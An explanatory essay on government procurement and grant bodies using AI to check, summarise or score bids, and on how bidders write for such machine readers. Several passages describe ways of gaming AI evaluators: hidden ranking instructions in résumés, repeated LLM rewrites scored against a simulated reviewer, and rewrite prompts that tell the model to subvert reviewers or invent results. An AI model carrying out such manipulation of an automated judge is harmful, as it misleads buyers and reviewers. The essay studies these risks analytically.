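# Bids written for AI evaluators and the risk of a race to the bottom in proposal quality

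## What is a bid supposed to tell the buyer?

A bid is a document in which a supplier says what it offers, at what price, and why the buyer should choose it. Governments ask for written bids when they buy things too complicated to choose on price alone. Research funders ask for a similar document, the grant proposal. Until recently only people read bids and proposals, but public agencies have begun to process some of them with large language models (LLMs), AI systems that are trained on text and can write, summarise and judge documents. An AI system that checks, summarises or scores submissions is an AI evaluator, whether or not a person makes the final decision.

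Bidders who expect an AI evaluator can write for the machine, choosing wording, structure or content to raise their scores. This may be harmless, and it could even make bids clearer. The risk is a race to the bottom, in which each bidder gains by writing for the machine but the buyer ends up worse informed when they all do it. How much the buyer could lose depends on how much buyers were learning from bids before.

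### From published criteria to an award

In August 2025 the US Air Force sought bids to supply intelligence analysts to support a centre that works against drug trafficking and organised crime. The details are public because a losing bidder complained to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which hears disputes over federal contracts and ruled on this one in *DarkStar Intelligence, LLC* (2026).

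The Air Force began by publishing its criteria in a solicitation, the formal request for bids. A facility clearance was pass or fail. Two other criteria would be rated from "unacceptable" to "outstanding": the firm's technical approach and understanding of the mission, and its answers to scenario questions. The Air Force also stated in the solicitation that technical merit would count for significantly more than price.

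Twelve firms sent bids. Evaluators listed the strengths and weaknesses they found and assigned ratings. DarkStar Intelligence got "good" on both rated criteria and asked for $73.0 million. Starlo Innovation got "outstanding" on both and asked for $80.4 million. Officials then decided that the better-rated bid was worth another $7.4 million and gave Starlo the work. The US government calls this process source selection and the last step the trade-off.

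The trade-off can also favor the lower price. GAO's *Highlight Technologies, Inc* (2026) concerned data-analytics support for the General Services Administration. A firm rated "excellent" on every factor except price bid $42.9 million and lost to a firm rated "good" on every factor that bid $33.9 million. GAO upheld that choice too. Ratings are only guides, and officials must look at the reasons for them.

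Both cases were orders under existing umbrella agreements, and such orders follow a more streamlined procedure. Big stand-alone purchases usually fall under Part 15 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's rulebook for buying. The current text, *FAR Overhaul*, requires agencies to state in advance every factor that will affect the award and its relative importance, and to evaluate quality as well as price. Agencies need not trade quality off against price. They may announce that they will take the cheapest acceptable bid, in which case the writing only has to be acceptable, or the highest-rated bid at a fair price, in which case the rating almost entirely determines who wins.

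Grant competitions work differently, chiefly because price is not scored. At the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, fellow scientists score a proposal from 1 to 9 on the importance of the research and again on its rigour and feasibility. Under NIH's *Simplified Peer Review Framework*, they rate the team's expertise and resources only as sufficient or not, a change meant to reduce the influence of reputation, and the budget does not affect the score. A good score does not guarantee funding. NIH has given up "paylines", the score cut-offs that around half of its institutes had used (NIH, 2025). Applications still go through two levels of peer review (NIH, 2026), then staff draw up funding plans and the institute directors decide.

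### Why the buyer relies on a document

The Air Force wanted to know how well each firm would perform over the next several years, which nobody can observe in advance. The economist Michael Spence described employers in the same position in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). An employer commits to a wage before learning what the worker can do, and so has to judge by whatever is visible beforehand. Agencies have some evidence besides the bid, notably a firm's record on earlier contracts, which Part 15 normally requires them to evaluate, but much of the remaining evidence is text.

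A buyer can learn from that text in two ways. The obvious way is through its content, such as the methods, staff and commitments it describes. 18F's *How to evaluate bids and proposals*, a guide to judging software bids maintained by current and former federal employees, describes some of what evaluators look for. Good signs include a reasoned choice of tools and candour about what the firm cannot yet know. Red flags include "shall comply" with no specifics and access to a résumé database in place of named people.

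Less of a bid is binding than an outsider might expect. In *The Revolutionary Overhaul of FAR Part 15*, the contracting analyst Vernon Edwards divides a bid into an offer, which consists of promises, and other information that doesn't commit the bidder to anything. By his account, much of what evaluators assess is this non-binding information.

The other way a buyer can learn is from the effort behind the bid. Spence's example of schooling shows how. Suppose some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2, and the employer cannot tell which is which. Schooling doesn't change what a worker is worth, but each unit costs the weaker workers 1 and the stronger ones a half, in money, time or strain. The employer offers a wage of 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of schooling and 1 to everyone else. A weaker worker who enrols ends up with 0.5, so is better off staying out and earning 1.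 A stronger worker who enrols ends up with 1.25, so is better off enrolling. The employer can now tell them apart. If each unit cost the weaker workers a half as well, everyone would enrol and the employer could no longer tell them apart.

A bid can be a costly signal, which reveals quality because it is harder or more expensive for weak candidates to produce. Edwards (2022), in *Contracting Process Inertia*, examined a draft NASA solicitation for research and engineering services that ran to 112 pages, plus a 94-page description of the work and a list of 87 further documents. Bidders would have about 60 days to respond with a technical essay of at most 35 pages. A firm that already knows the work should find that essay easier to write than a firm that has to learn it first, so a specific and well-informed essay is some evidence of competence, apart from what it promises.

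The signal was always imperfect, though. A firm with a full-time bid-writing department can also write bids cheaply, whether or not its engineers are good. Edwards thought the NASA exercise favoured the existing contractor and might put off capable small firms. Someone also has to pay for the effort of bidding. Gross and Bergstrom (2018) modelled grant competitions in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions* and found that the effort researchers spend on proposals may be comparable to the entire scientific value of the funded research, especially when few proposals win. If LLMs make bids cheap to write, bidders will save money even though buyers may lose a signal.

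### Three meanings of "proposal quality"

People who say that AI will raise or lower the quality of proposals can mean different things by "quality". They may mean polish, such as fluent prose, tidy structure and the right format. They may mean informativeness, which is how well a proposal lets its reader tell stronger bidders from weaker ones. Or they may mean the merit of the underlying offer, which is whether the supplier would do good work at the proposed price.

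A frank and detailed bid from a mediocre firm is informative but has little merit. How informative a bid is also depends partly on the competition. If twelve bids make the same fluent claims, none of them helps the buyer choose, however good each looks alone.

Even a careful evaluation can leave it unclear which of the three is at issue. The Air Force's evaluators found DarkStar's "articulation" of its experience with law enforcement less developed than the rest of its bid, and treated this as a substantive risk that officials would have to supervise the work more closely. DarkStar replied that the solicitation had not called for more about the law enforcement agencies themselves, and that adding it would have been "useless filler and fluff". GAO sided with the Air Force because the criteria had asked bidders to articulate exactly this. Its decision does not show whether the missing text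 would have revealed real knowledge or merely earned a higher rating.

In a race to the bottom, informativeness and merit fall, though polish may well rise. *When Excellence Stops Producing Knowledge* (2026), a practitioner's essay on research funding, predicts but does not measure how this happens. Polish that is easy to produce is weaker evidence of competence, but evaluators keep rewarding it, so applicants keep competing on it. Merit could suffer in two ways. A buyer who can no longer tell bidders apart will more often pick a weak one, and firms that see text winning contracts may spend on text what they would otherwise have spent on the work.

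### The "essay-writing contest"

Distrust of written bids is much older than LLMs. Edwards (2024), in *Postscript II*, traces the American procedure to aircraft design competitions in the 1920s. Bidders submitted actual designs, so officials reading the submissions were inspecting part of the goods. After Congress let agencies use competitive negotiation freely in 1984, they applied the elaborate procedures developed for weapons to guard services and cleaning. A cleaning firm has no design to submit, so it can only describe how it would do the job.

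Since the early 1990s the law professor Ralph Nash, with his colleague John Cibinic and Edwards, has called the result an essay-writing contest. They argue that because the solicitation already states what the government wants and on what terms, the bidder's account of its "understanding" and "approach" adds little or nothing to the contract and only helps evaluators compare firms. In their view, it tests knowledge and rhetorical skill, and too often the winner is the firm that writes a good essay, whatever its ability to do the work. Firms adapted, and by 1994 a paper at a conference of proposal managers was recommending reusable "plans" and stock blurbs on quality management.

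In *'Show, don't tell' takes hold in federal contracting*, Kelman (2019) repeated the charge that traditional contractors were better at writing proposals than at producing good work, and judged it exaggerated but not entirely wrong. Nash, in an addendum to Edwards's NASA article, blamed the agencies, since Part 15 does not require technical and management essays.

These critics know the system well and their testimony deserves weight, but none of them compared evaluation scores with later performance. Asked whether the system delivers best value, Edwards answered "Who knows?" If the critics are right, bids contain less information for AI to destroy than it might seem. But the article in which Nash and his colleagues first made the charge criticized only the descriptions and promises in a bid. It treated experience, past performance, key staff and facilities separately, as facts about the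 bidder. Descriptions and promises are also the parts an LLM can most easily supply, and by 2024 Edwards was asking whose understanding a bid prepared with ChatGPT would demonstrate.

### What an AI evaluator might be doing

How bidders adapt will depend on which job the machine has. It may check compliance, write summaries for officials, or score.

A compliance check tests whether a bid contains everything the solicitation demands, in the required place. Human officials already apply this test strictly. In GAO's *QED Systems, LLC* (2025), the Army had rejected a bid because one document, a small-business participation plan, was missing, although the bidder insisted that the data was in its cost narrative. GAO held that bidders must submit a well-written proposal and that agencies need not search for the information. In GAO's *Dawson Technical, Inc* (2026), a construction firm had listed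 its parent company on its team sheet but supplied no role or commitment letter for it. The Navy eliminated the bid, and GAO agreed that officials did not have to guess what the firm meant.

When software checks bids, the safe course for a bidder is to copy the solicitation's headings and vocabulary and put each answer where the software will search for it. Much of that would help a human reader too, but it uses up pages and can reward bidders for paraphrasing the requirements. NASA's draft instructions told bidders that such paraphrasing was not acceptable, but a crude checker that matches words might pass it.

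If the AI evaluator writes summaries, the official may read one page instead of 35. Bidders then have reason to write what a summary will keep, probably bold claims that are easy to extract and appear more than once, and little reason to include caveats. 18F counts candour about uncertainty as a good sign, but a summary could omit it or present it as a weakness. DarkStar's rating depended on what the evaluators called a "subtle imbalance" across its whole approach, which a summary could easily miss.

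Bidders have the strongest reason to write for the machine when it scores bids, because they gain from including anything that raises the score, whether or not it has to do with merit. The sums can be large. In the Air Force contest, one step up the scale on two criteria outweighed $7.4 million. In principle, the official who makes the trade-off is a safeguard, because they must look past the rating to the reasons for it. That safeguard is weaker if the model also wrote the list of strengths and weaknesses.

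## Who uses AI to read bids, and how do bidders respond?

Governments mostly use AI in procurement for tasks other than reading bids. Open Contracting Partnership's *AI in public procurement* lists 37 uses around the world, nearly all of them for other tasks, such as sorting purchases into categories, answering suppliers' questions or looking for collusion in bidding patterns. In May 2026, George Mason University's *AI in Government Source Selection* described US agencies as only beginning to explore using AI to evaluate bids.

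Evidence that some agencies use AI to read bids comes from a few notices to bidders, the inventories of AI uses that US civilian agencies publish each year, and the trade press. Lawyers who represent contractors gathered much of this evidence. *Disclosure for thee but not for me* (Timm, 2026) reviews the inventories. *Should the Government Use AI Tools to Evaluate Contract Proposals?*, from Burr & Forman, the law firm where Timm is a partner, quotes the most explicit notice. *DTA exploring AI use in tender evaluations* (Pollock, 2025) reports the plans of Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), which advises the federal government on technology.

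| Job | Buyer | What the AI does | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking compliance | US Department of Veterans Affairs | Automated compliance checks and analysis of procurement documents | In the 2026 inventory | Timm |
| Checking compliance | US Department of Energy | A tool named "AI for Vendor Compliance" | In the 2026 inventory | Timm |
| Vetting suppliers | US General Services Administration (GSA) | Risk profiles of suppliers, updated continuously | Reported as live | Open Contracting Partnership |
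| Processing applications | Hansel, Finland's central purchasing agency | Handles requests to take part in standing purchasing schemes | Piloted from 2023 | Open Contracting Partnership |
| Summarising and flagging | US Special Operations Command | Summaries, compliance checks, possible strengths, weaknesses and risks | Announced as possible | Burr & Forman |
| Drafting findings | US Department of Health and Human Services | Help with reviews and with drafting technical evaluations | In the 2026 inventory | Timm |
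| Scoring | Australian DTA | A machine score beside each human score | Trialled internally, use announced | Pollock |
| Scoring | South African National Treasury | Supplier scores that include socioeconomic criteria | Listed, stage unclear | Open Contracting Partnership |

An entry in a US inventory shows that an agency has reported a tool, but not that evaluators use it on live bids every day. It's also hard to tell what some tools do from their names. "AI for Vendor Compliance", for example, might check bids against a solicitation, or check suppliers against a rule unrelated to what they write.

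The GSA profiles describe suppliers rather than their bids. Before awarding a contract, a US agency must determine that the winner is "responsible", which roughly means solvent, honest and able to do the work. A profile that software keeps up to date could help the agency decide this, and a firm can do little to change its profile by rewording a bid.

The tool in the Health and Human Services entry is closer to the award decision, because it helps draft technical evaluations and may influence the reasons for a rating as well as the wording of the evaluation.

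Special Operations Command has been more open than most agencies about using AI to read bids. In a solicitation for an umbrella agreement, it warned bidders that it might use AI to summarise their bids, check them against the requirements and highlight "areas of potential strength, weakness, or risk". It promised that government staff alone would make every final judgement. Burr & Forman, a law firm that represents contractors, objected that strengths and weaknesses are essentially the entire basis for the award in this kind of competition. The firm's point is fair, even though it speaks for contractors. An official who starts from an AI-generated list of strengths can remove one, but is less likely to search the bid for any the software missed. The Command also told bidders that the system would not save its output, so a losing bidder would have little chance of finding out what the software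 had flagged.

The Australian plan gives the fullest public account of how an agency would use an AI's score. The DTA wants AI to help assess large rounds of supplier applications. A human evaluator and the AI both score each application. If the two scores are close, the AI's assessment supports the decision. If they are far apart, or if the applicant's case study is rated unacceptable, the agency sets the AI's score aside and a second person reviews the application. If the evaluators can't agree, the chair decides. The AI cannot reject an application or judge value for money.

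Under these rules, an applicant who impresses the software but not the human gains only a second human reader. But if the human scores a poor application too generously and the machine score is also inflated, nobody else will look at it. The check also works better if the person scores first, because people tend to drift towards a number they have already seen. By October 2025 the agency had spent 18 months on research and internal trials, and it said that AI could streamline evaluation. Pollock's report has no figure for how often the human and AI scores agreed.

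### Two disputes about evaluator error

At least two losing bidders in the United States have publicly accused an agency of letting AI misjudge their bids. Both accusations are about mistakes by evaluators, so neither is evidence that bidders game AI evaluators.

GAO's *Salient CRGT, Inc* (2026), decided in January, addressed an allegation that an agency had relied on AI in place of its evaluators. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency wanted a firm to run cloud services for the government's personnel-vetting system, and 11 firms responded. Omni Fed won with a quote of $472.2 million and the highest rating on both its technical approach and its case study. Salient quoted $550.2 million and got the lowest rating on both. It protested on many grounds, including the alleged use of AI. The agency replied that "human evaluators" had assessed the quotations. Salient did not respond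 to that point, so GAO dismissed the allegation as abandoned in a footnote.

GAO therefore never decided whether AI had played a part, or whether it would have mattered. The case would have been a poor test of either question anyway. Even if Salient had received top ratings throughout, it would still have cost about $78 million more than an equally rated rival. The two factors on which it did badly were oral presentations, so the dispute had little to do with how software reads written bids.

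Trax International's complaint concerned an Army contract for support services at White Sands Missile Range, a weapons-testing site in New Mexico. Trax bid $420.0 million and lost to the incumbent, Southwest Range Services, which bid $449.4 million. Evaluators rated both firms "outstanding" overall for mission capability, but they credited Southwest with more strengths and recorded a weakness in Trax's plan for the existing workforce. They said Trax planned to mirror the range's own organisational structure. Trax replied that its bid mentioned mirroring only once, in a different section.

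The Army conceded that it had "errantly assigned" the weakness. GAO still denied the protest in *TRAX International Corporation* (2026) because the official who chose Southwest had listed the weakness but had not relied on it when explaining why Southwest's bid was better. The decision does not mention AI.

Trax sued in the US Court of Federal Claims in late July 2026. Defense One's *Did AI blow a $450M Army contract decision?* reported that Trax called the weakness found in its bid a "classic AI hallucination", meaning something that a model had made up, and alleged that nobody on the evaluation board had checked it. Trax argued that removing the weakness could have changed the award, given the $29.4 million difference between the two bids. The Army has said that the selecting official did not use AI to evaluate the bids. Federal News Network's *Lawsuit over Army’s use of AI in contract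 award could increase transparency* reported that, according to Trax, the Army "refused to say" whether the evaluation board did. The distinction matters because Trax also says that the official simply adopted the board's findings. By early December 2026 the press had reported no ruling.

Trax has not shown publicly that AI was involved. A false statement about a bid is the sort of mistake a language model makes, but a tired person could just as easily have attached the remark about mirroring to the wrong section, since Trax itself says the remark appeared elsewhere in its bid. If the suit survives a motion to dismiss, the Army may have to disclose what its board used, and one contracts lawyer told Federal News Network that much of the news would come then.

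Whatever the court decides, the suit gives other firms a defensive reason to write bids for AI evaluators. A firm may rewrite its bid because it fears that software will misread it, without seeking points it hasn't earned.

### What bidders know about their reader

US agencies disclose little about how they use AI to read bids. Bidders respond to what they believe about how their bids are read, so their behaviour depends on what agencies disclose as well as what they do.

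In 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies to list their uses of AI every year and identify the "high-impact" ones. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. On Timm's reading, civilian agencies must announce such a use in the solicitation and follow minimum practices for managing its risks. The Defense Department is exempt.

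Timm found only a handful of solicitations that mention the possible use of generative AI in evaluation, all of them from Defense, the exempt department. Civilian agencies listed more than 50 uses of generative AI and related tools in procurement or administration in 2026. They labelled one of these high-impact, a Veterans Affairs system for claims and financial decisions, but did not give that label to the Health and Human Services tool for drafting technical evaluations.

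Timm, who litigates bid protests, thinks there is "no doubt" that evaluating bids with generative AI is high-impact. An agency could argue that losing a contract does not affect rights or safety, or that a summary is not a principal basis for a decision that a person makes. The count of 50 probably also includes tools that aren't used on bids. Timm cites an inspector general's criticism of Veterans Affairs, whose leaders had likened AI chat tools to a search engine, but that review was about clinical use. Even so, the basic complaint largely holds. A firm can almost never tell from a civilian solicitation whether software will read its bid.

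Some evaluators may also be using chatbots without their agency's approval, a practice lawyers call shadow AI. *Shadow AI in Government Contract Proposal Evaluations* (National Law Review, 2026), a legal advice article for contractors, lists supposed signs of it in evaluators' reports, including formulaic language and misstatements of what a bid contained, but gives no proven case. Hurried human evaluators also write formulaic reports with mistakes, so a bidder who looks for these signs will often find them whether or not AI was involved.

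Agencies ask vendors to disclose more about their use of AI than the agencies disclose about their own. The Department of Commerce (2026) has told vendors to name any AI tool they used to prepare a quote, describe how much it contributed, and explain how people checked the results. Vendors that omit this information may become ineligible. GSA issued a version of its contract clause on AI for immediate use on 1 October 2026 (Will, 2026). The June draft would have required contractors to disclose their use of generative AI in performing a contract, but Timm pointed out that it put no matching duty on GSA.

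The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) requires the selecting official to exercise and document independent judgement, as the Yale Journal on Regulation explains, but it has no rule on how agencies may use AI during evaluation. In late October 2026, industry and legal experts called on the FAR Council, which oversees the regulation, to set standards, according to Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026).

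Alan Chvotkin, a contracts lawyer whom Federal News Network interviewed about the Trax suit, thought disclosure probably wouldn't change much about how firms write, but that it might, since a compliance check differs from an evaluation. That seems right as far as it goes, because a bidder who knew that software would only check for missing documents would have no reason to tune the rest of the text.

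Firms may adapt their bids even when agencies don't disclose whether they use AI. Rewriting a bid with an LLM is cheap compared with a contract worth tens of millions of dollars, so even a modest suspicion that software will read the bid may be enough. National Law Review advises contractors to assume that AI summaries will increasingly influence evaluations, and to draft accordingly. A firm that doesn't know how an agency uses AI will sensibly prepare for software that might check, summarise or score its bid, and it will send the result to agencies that use no AI as well as to those that do. But if an agency disclosed everything, including the model and its instructions, bidders could practise on the same system.

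### How bidders adapt

Nobody seems to have published a count of how often bidders write bids for AI evaluators. The nearest figure comes from Loopio, which sells software for answering solicitations. In its 2026 survey, 79% of proposal teams had used generative AI to prepare responses, which could mean anything from checking grammar to writing whole sections. The remaining evidence is mostly advice and commentary from consultants and lawyers with services to sell, so it is a better guide to what bidders could do than to what they actually do.

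John Belden, who cites the Loopio survey, is one of those consultants. His firm, UpperEdge, advises companies on buying large technology projects. He argues that suppliers can increasingly assume a proposal will be read by both the client's evaluation team and an LLM that helps the team interpret it. Suppliers have spent decades learning how human evaluators respond to language and structure, and they now have every incentive to learn the same about LLMs.

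The mildest response is to mirror the solicitation's headings, which bid writers did long before LLMs because human evaluators work through checklists too. National Law Review recommends clear organisation, precise terminology and highly structured technical explanations to protect against distortion by AI. Nearly all of this helps human readers, though they lose a little when a firm has to split its best idea across several headings. Structure does not guarantee a correct reading either. Trax says its bid had a passage on what would happen to existing staff, but the evaluators still attached a remark from another section to it.

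A bidder can also state compliance outright, requirement by requirement. Suppose a solicitation requires a help desk to answer 90% of calls within a minute. One firm writes that it will comply with the 90% requirement. Another writes that it will put eleven people on the day shift, because that many met the same target on an earlier contract. A crude checker may pass both, but a human evaluator learns something only from the second, and 18F's guide counts the first kind of answer as a red flag. Still, a short table showing where the bid answers each requirement is easy to make and saves an evaluator much searching.

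Belden describes proposal teams using AI to check drafts against the requirements, remove inconsistencies and tailor answers to the buyer's stated priorities. These teams could easily also give an LLM the published criteria and ask it to rate the draft as an evaluator would. Bid teams have long asked colleagues to do this, but an LLM does it in minutes, as often as the firm likes, and even a small firm with no bid department can afford it.

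The human reader may gain a lot from a rehearsal. If it reveals that the bid never names a project manager, and the firm then names one, the buyer is better informed. But a rehearsal also shows a firm what an evaluator might hold against it, and the easiest fix is often to delete the passage. A firm that admits it doesn't yet know which database it will need may cut the admission after the rehearsal flags it as a weakness. The evaluator then doesn't see the candour that 18F recommends looking for.

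Even additions to a bid don't always improve it. If a simulated evaluator had warned DarkStar, the losing bidder in the Air Force contest, that its account of its law enforcement experience was thin, the firm could have added real knowledge or filler, and might have received the same rating either way.

In a rehearsal, people still do the writing. A firm can hand that over too, by having an LLM write several versions of a section, scoring each one, keeping the best and repeating. This may or may not raise the score that an agency's own system would give, though the prose may well become smoother for human readers. But nobody chose the final wording for its accuracy. A caveat that lowers the score by half a point drops out after a few rounds, without anyone at the firm deciding to mislead. The people who sign the bid may not notice that it now promises slightly more than they meant.

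*When every proposal is good, what does the government evaluate next?* (2026), a proposal consultant's commentary published by Federal News Network, describes written proposals as a minimum expectation and no longer a competitive advantage. If firms believe that, some will settle for competent proposals and put their remaining effort elsewhere, while others will look for something extra to include.

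At the dubious end of the range, bidders pad their proposals with claims they can't support, such as a "proven" method with no record behind it. These claims waste evaluators' time, and an evaluator who believes them may pick the wrong firm. Subtler padding uses words that sound like commitments. In Belden's examples from commercial deals, a supplier offers "committed resources" under a contract that lets it swap staff freely, or a "fixed price" with assumptions that pass most of the uncertainty back to the client. It may also advertise a large discount from a figure that was never a credible market price.

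Belden was reviewing a draft agreement for a client that had asked for "off-ramps", points at which it could leave the project if things went badly. An LLM called the off-ramps a significant advantage for the client, but the conditions attached to them made them extremely difficult to use, and the agreement also restricted the client's ordinary right to terminate. This is a single anecdote from someone whose firm sells expert review of such contracts, but it shows why a bidder might expect an AI evaluator to favor language about client protection whether or not the protection is real.

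Human evaluators also reward promises to use AI. In a case that Timm describes, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration chose an offer that cost 15% more from a firm that said it would use Google's Gemini model to keep documents up to date. The agency justified the premium partly by the importance of AI to its mission. The evaluation criteria had not mentioned AI, but GAO accepted that AI was connected to them. The firm's plan may be good, but its competitors will also have noticed that they can add a promise to use AI in one sentence.

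Some job applicants make hidden attempts to influence the AI that reads their résumés. One study that Belden cites found such attempts in roughly 1% of about 200,000 résumés, though fewer than a tenth of those were crude instructions to rank the applicant first. Belden knows of no evidence that major technology suppliers hide instructions in their bids.

A supplier can also influence the AI before the client issues a solicitation. Large technology firms publish many articles about their methods and what they consider best practice. A client who asks an LLM what to require from a supplier may get an answer that draws on those articles and put it into the solicitation. The firm that wrote the articles could then submit a bid that closely matches the requirements. Belden raises this as a possibility but gives no documented case. It would be harder to catch than padding, because every statement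 in the bid could be true and the evaluator would be comparing it with criteria that the bidder had helped to shape.

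## Does rewriting a document for an AI evaluator raise its score?

Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which an AI evaluator scored the same bid before and after a rewrite. Researchers have done this with scientific papers and run related tests on job applications. Rewriting usually raised average scores, but the gains were small and many documents scored lower.

Rewording a bid won't achieve much if the evaluator reliably picks out good work, but a bidder can raise the score with little effort if the evaluator responds mostly to wording. So it helps to know first how well AI judges documents that nobody has tuned for it.

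### Judging documents that nobody has gamed

The test closest to procurement comes from Poland, where the National Appeal Chamber hears disputes over public contracts. Lawyers who want to join the chamber sit an exam in which they write a judgment on a set case. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) entered three LLMs for the 2025 exam, and the official committee marked their judgments. The researchers then gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the same judgments, the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis.

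The committee gave the three judgments 37, 30 and 8 points out of 100, all below the pass mark of 50, while GPT-4o gave them 88, 90 and 85. Their marks for the better two judgments were close on language, but their marks on the law were far apart. The committee gave all three judgments zero out of 30 for their use of legal provisions, while GPT-4o gave each one 28. One judgment cited articles that don't exist, and another did little more than repeat provisions already in the exam paper.

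The narrow gaps between the marks would matter more to a buyer than the high marks themselves, because the best bid would still win if every bid scored 50 points too high. GPT-4o's scores for the top and bottom judgments were only 5 points apart, while the committee's were 29 points apart, and GPT-4o's top-ranked judgment was the committee's second. When gaps are that small, a few points gained from wording can change the order.

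Three documents is a small sample, and these were unusually deceptive. Even the committee thought they looked sound at first and found the faults on closer reading.

The same project got much better results from narrow checks. GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, extracted yes-or-no facts from 101 cases, such as whether a representative had filed the appeal and whether the appellant had notified the public body, and got 98.6% of them right on average. An agency that uses software only to look for missing documents is using it for a task that models could already do well in 2025, but this result doesn't show that they can rate merit.

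Research proposals, like bids, describe work nobody has done yet. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, wrote all the proposals. Ten experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test used 92 pairs of proposals that a researcher had scored at least two points apart and felt strongly confident about.

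Baig and colleagues estimated that other experts would agree with these choices 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. With only 92 pairs, random guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%, so Fable 5 only narrowly beat guessing, and none of the other models clearly did. Some of the other models, including Anthropic's Opus 5, were newer than Fable 5.

People found the task hard too. Before the discussions, the researchers' preferences matched their colleagues' only 53% of the time. A reader commenting on *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong worked out that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and thought this too little for a considered opinion. The commenter also thought the models had too little room to think. An agency choosing a supplier for several years could give people more time and models more room to think.

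The models gave too much weight to how well each proposal answered its question, even though the instructions told graders not to focus on this. When the researchers hid the question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same one. A bidder who repeatedly echoes the solicitation may benefit from the same tendency. The comparison is imperfect because an agency does want bidders to answer its questions, though it also wants more than that.

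### One automated rewrite

The simplest way to write for an AI evaluator is to ask an LLM for a rewrite, which most bidders could do. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, using 60 randomly chosen papers under review at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. An AI reviewer wrote a review of each paper and scored it from 1 to 10. The researchers gave the paper and the review to an LLM, asked once for a rewrite, and sent the result back to the AI reviewer without checking it. Each rewrite cost about 25 cents.

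They repeated the exercise with four prompts, two rewriting models and three reviewing models, for a total of 24 combinations. Scores rose by 0.45 points on average, and the gain was statistically significant in nearly every combination. One prompt told the rewriter to try to subvert the AI reviewer, but that can't explain the gains with the other three prompts. Noise is also an unlikely explanation, because random variation between runs should lower about as many scores as it raises.

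A rewrite could raise a paper's score without gaming the reviewer if clearer prose made the paper's existing merits easier to find. Baumann and colleagues accept that AI can make papers more readable. When they counted words to see what had changed, they found that the rewrites used more emphatic words, such as "strong" and "robust", and also more hedges, such as "may" and "suggests". Some edits changed more than the wording, but most of these were inventions, such as interpretations that the experiments didn't support.

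The hedges are surprising, because they should have become rarer if writing for an AI evaluator always removed caveats. Perhaps AI reviewers expect scientific papers to sound cautious, so a rewriter that imitates scientific prose adds hedges too. But scattered uses of "may" tell the reader far less than a plain statement of what went wrong, and counting words can't distinguish the two or show which changes raised the scores.

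The papers also became more alike, an effect called homogenisation. The researchers used software to convert each paper's abstract and introduction into a list of numbers representing meaning and style, then compared every paper with every other. Average similarity rose 6.5%, from 0.497 to 0.529, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. This increase is about as large as the typical variation in similarity between pairs of papers.

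The research was the same before and after rewriting, so much of the convergence is probably in style, though a single similarity score doesn't separate style from content. A buyer comparing twelve bids would lose little if they only sounded alike, but would lose more if the rewrites also replaced unusual, specific details with generic ones.

Baumann and colleagues argue that AI evaluators are easier targets than people because the same rewrite can raise scores from several models, while a trick that works on one human reviewer may not work on the next. In their experiment, rewrites by OpenAI's models also raised scores from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, though by less than they raised scores from OpenAI's own models. The history of bid writing suggests that the difference between people and models is smaller, since proposal managers were already recommending stock text in 1994 and presumably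 expected it to work on more than one official. But those managers had to learn from the occasional win or loss, while a firm can now test drafts on an LLM before submitting a bid.

### Ten rounds of edits

*Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) doubts that the earlier rewrites were purely cosmetic, because the prompt hadn't ruled out deeper changes. It reports a larger experiment, with tighter control over the edits, on 984 papers submitted to language technology conferences. The conferences had rejected about a third of them.

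A single model, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B, carried out every step. It reviewed a paper and gave it an overall score from 1 to 5. It next chose a type of edit from a fixed list, such as clarifying a statement or restructuring a passage, and changed the paper in response to the review. It then checked the edits and rejected any whose type wasn't on the list. The cycle ran ten times for each paper.

Hatzel and colleagues compared three sets of instructions for revising papers. The cosmetic instructions forbade any change of substance. The default instructions followed Baumann and colleagues' prompt, without the parts that might invite deeper changes, but did not forbid such changes. The third set told the model to do whatever it took to get the paper accepted and allowed it to make up results. The researchers also had the model rescore the original papers to see how much scores varied without edits.

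| Instructions | Score fell | Score stayed the same | Score rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits, rescoring only | 28% | 45% | 27% |
| Default | 25% | 44% | 31% |
| Fabrication allowed | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| Cosmetic edits only | 22% | 42% | 36% |

After ten rounds of cosmetic editing, 354 of 984 papers (36%) scored higher, but 267 scored higher when they were rescored without any edits. Most of the rises would therefore have happened anyway, which leaves about 87 extra rises, a quarter of the total. Editing also seems to have prevented some falls, since 220 papers scored lower after it, compared with 277 on rescoring alone. Rises outnumbered falls by 134 with editing, whereas falls outnumbered rises by 10 without it. The effect is real but small, and a single author couldn't count on it, since more than a fifth of the edited papers scored lower.

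Cosmetic editing added 17 percentage points to the share of rejected papers whose scores rose, compared with 5 points for accepted papers. If weaker bidders also gained more from editing, an AI evaluator's scores would separate them from strong bidders less well once everyone had edited. Some of the rejected papers may have been rejected partly because of poor writing, in which case editing fixed a real fault.

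The default edits moved scores in the same direction as the cosmetic ones, but the result wasn't statistically significant. Partly because they were running a dozen tests, the researchers set a strict threshold, accepting a result only if chance alone would produce it less than once in a thousand times. For the default edits, the figure was about 12 in a thousand. These edits may well have a small effect, but the experiment didn't establish one.

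That is still a much weaker result than Baumann and colleagues got from a similar prompt. Hatzel and colleagues had removed the instructions that could lead to deeper changes, so perhaps those changes, including the invented interpretations, produced much of the earlier gain. Baumann and colleagues used stronger rewriting models and let them rework the whole paper at once, which could also explain the gap.

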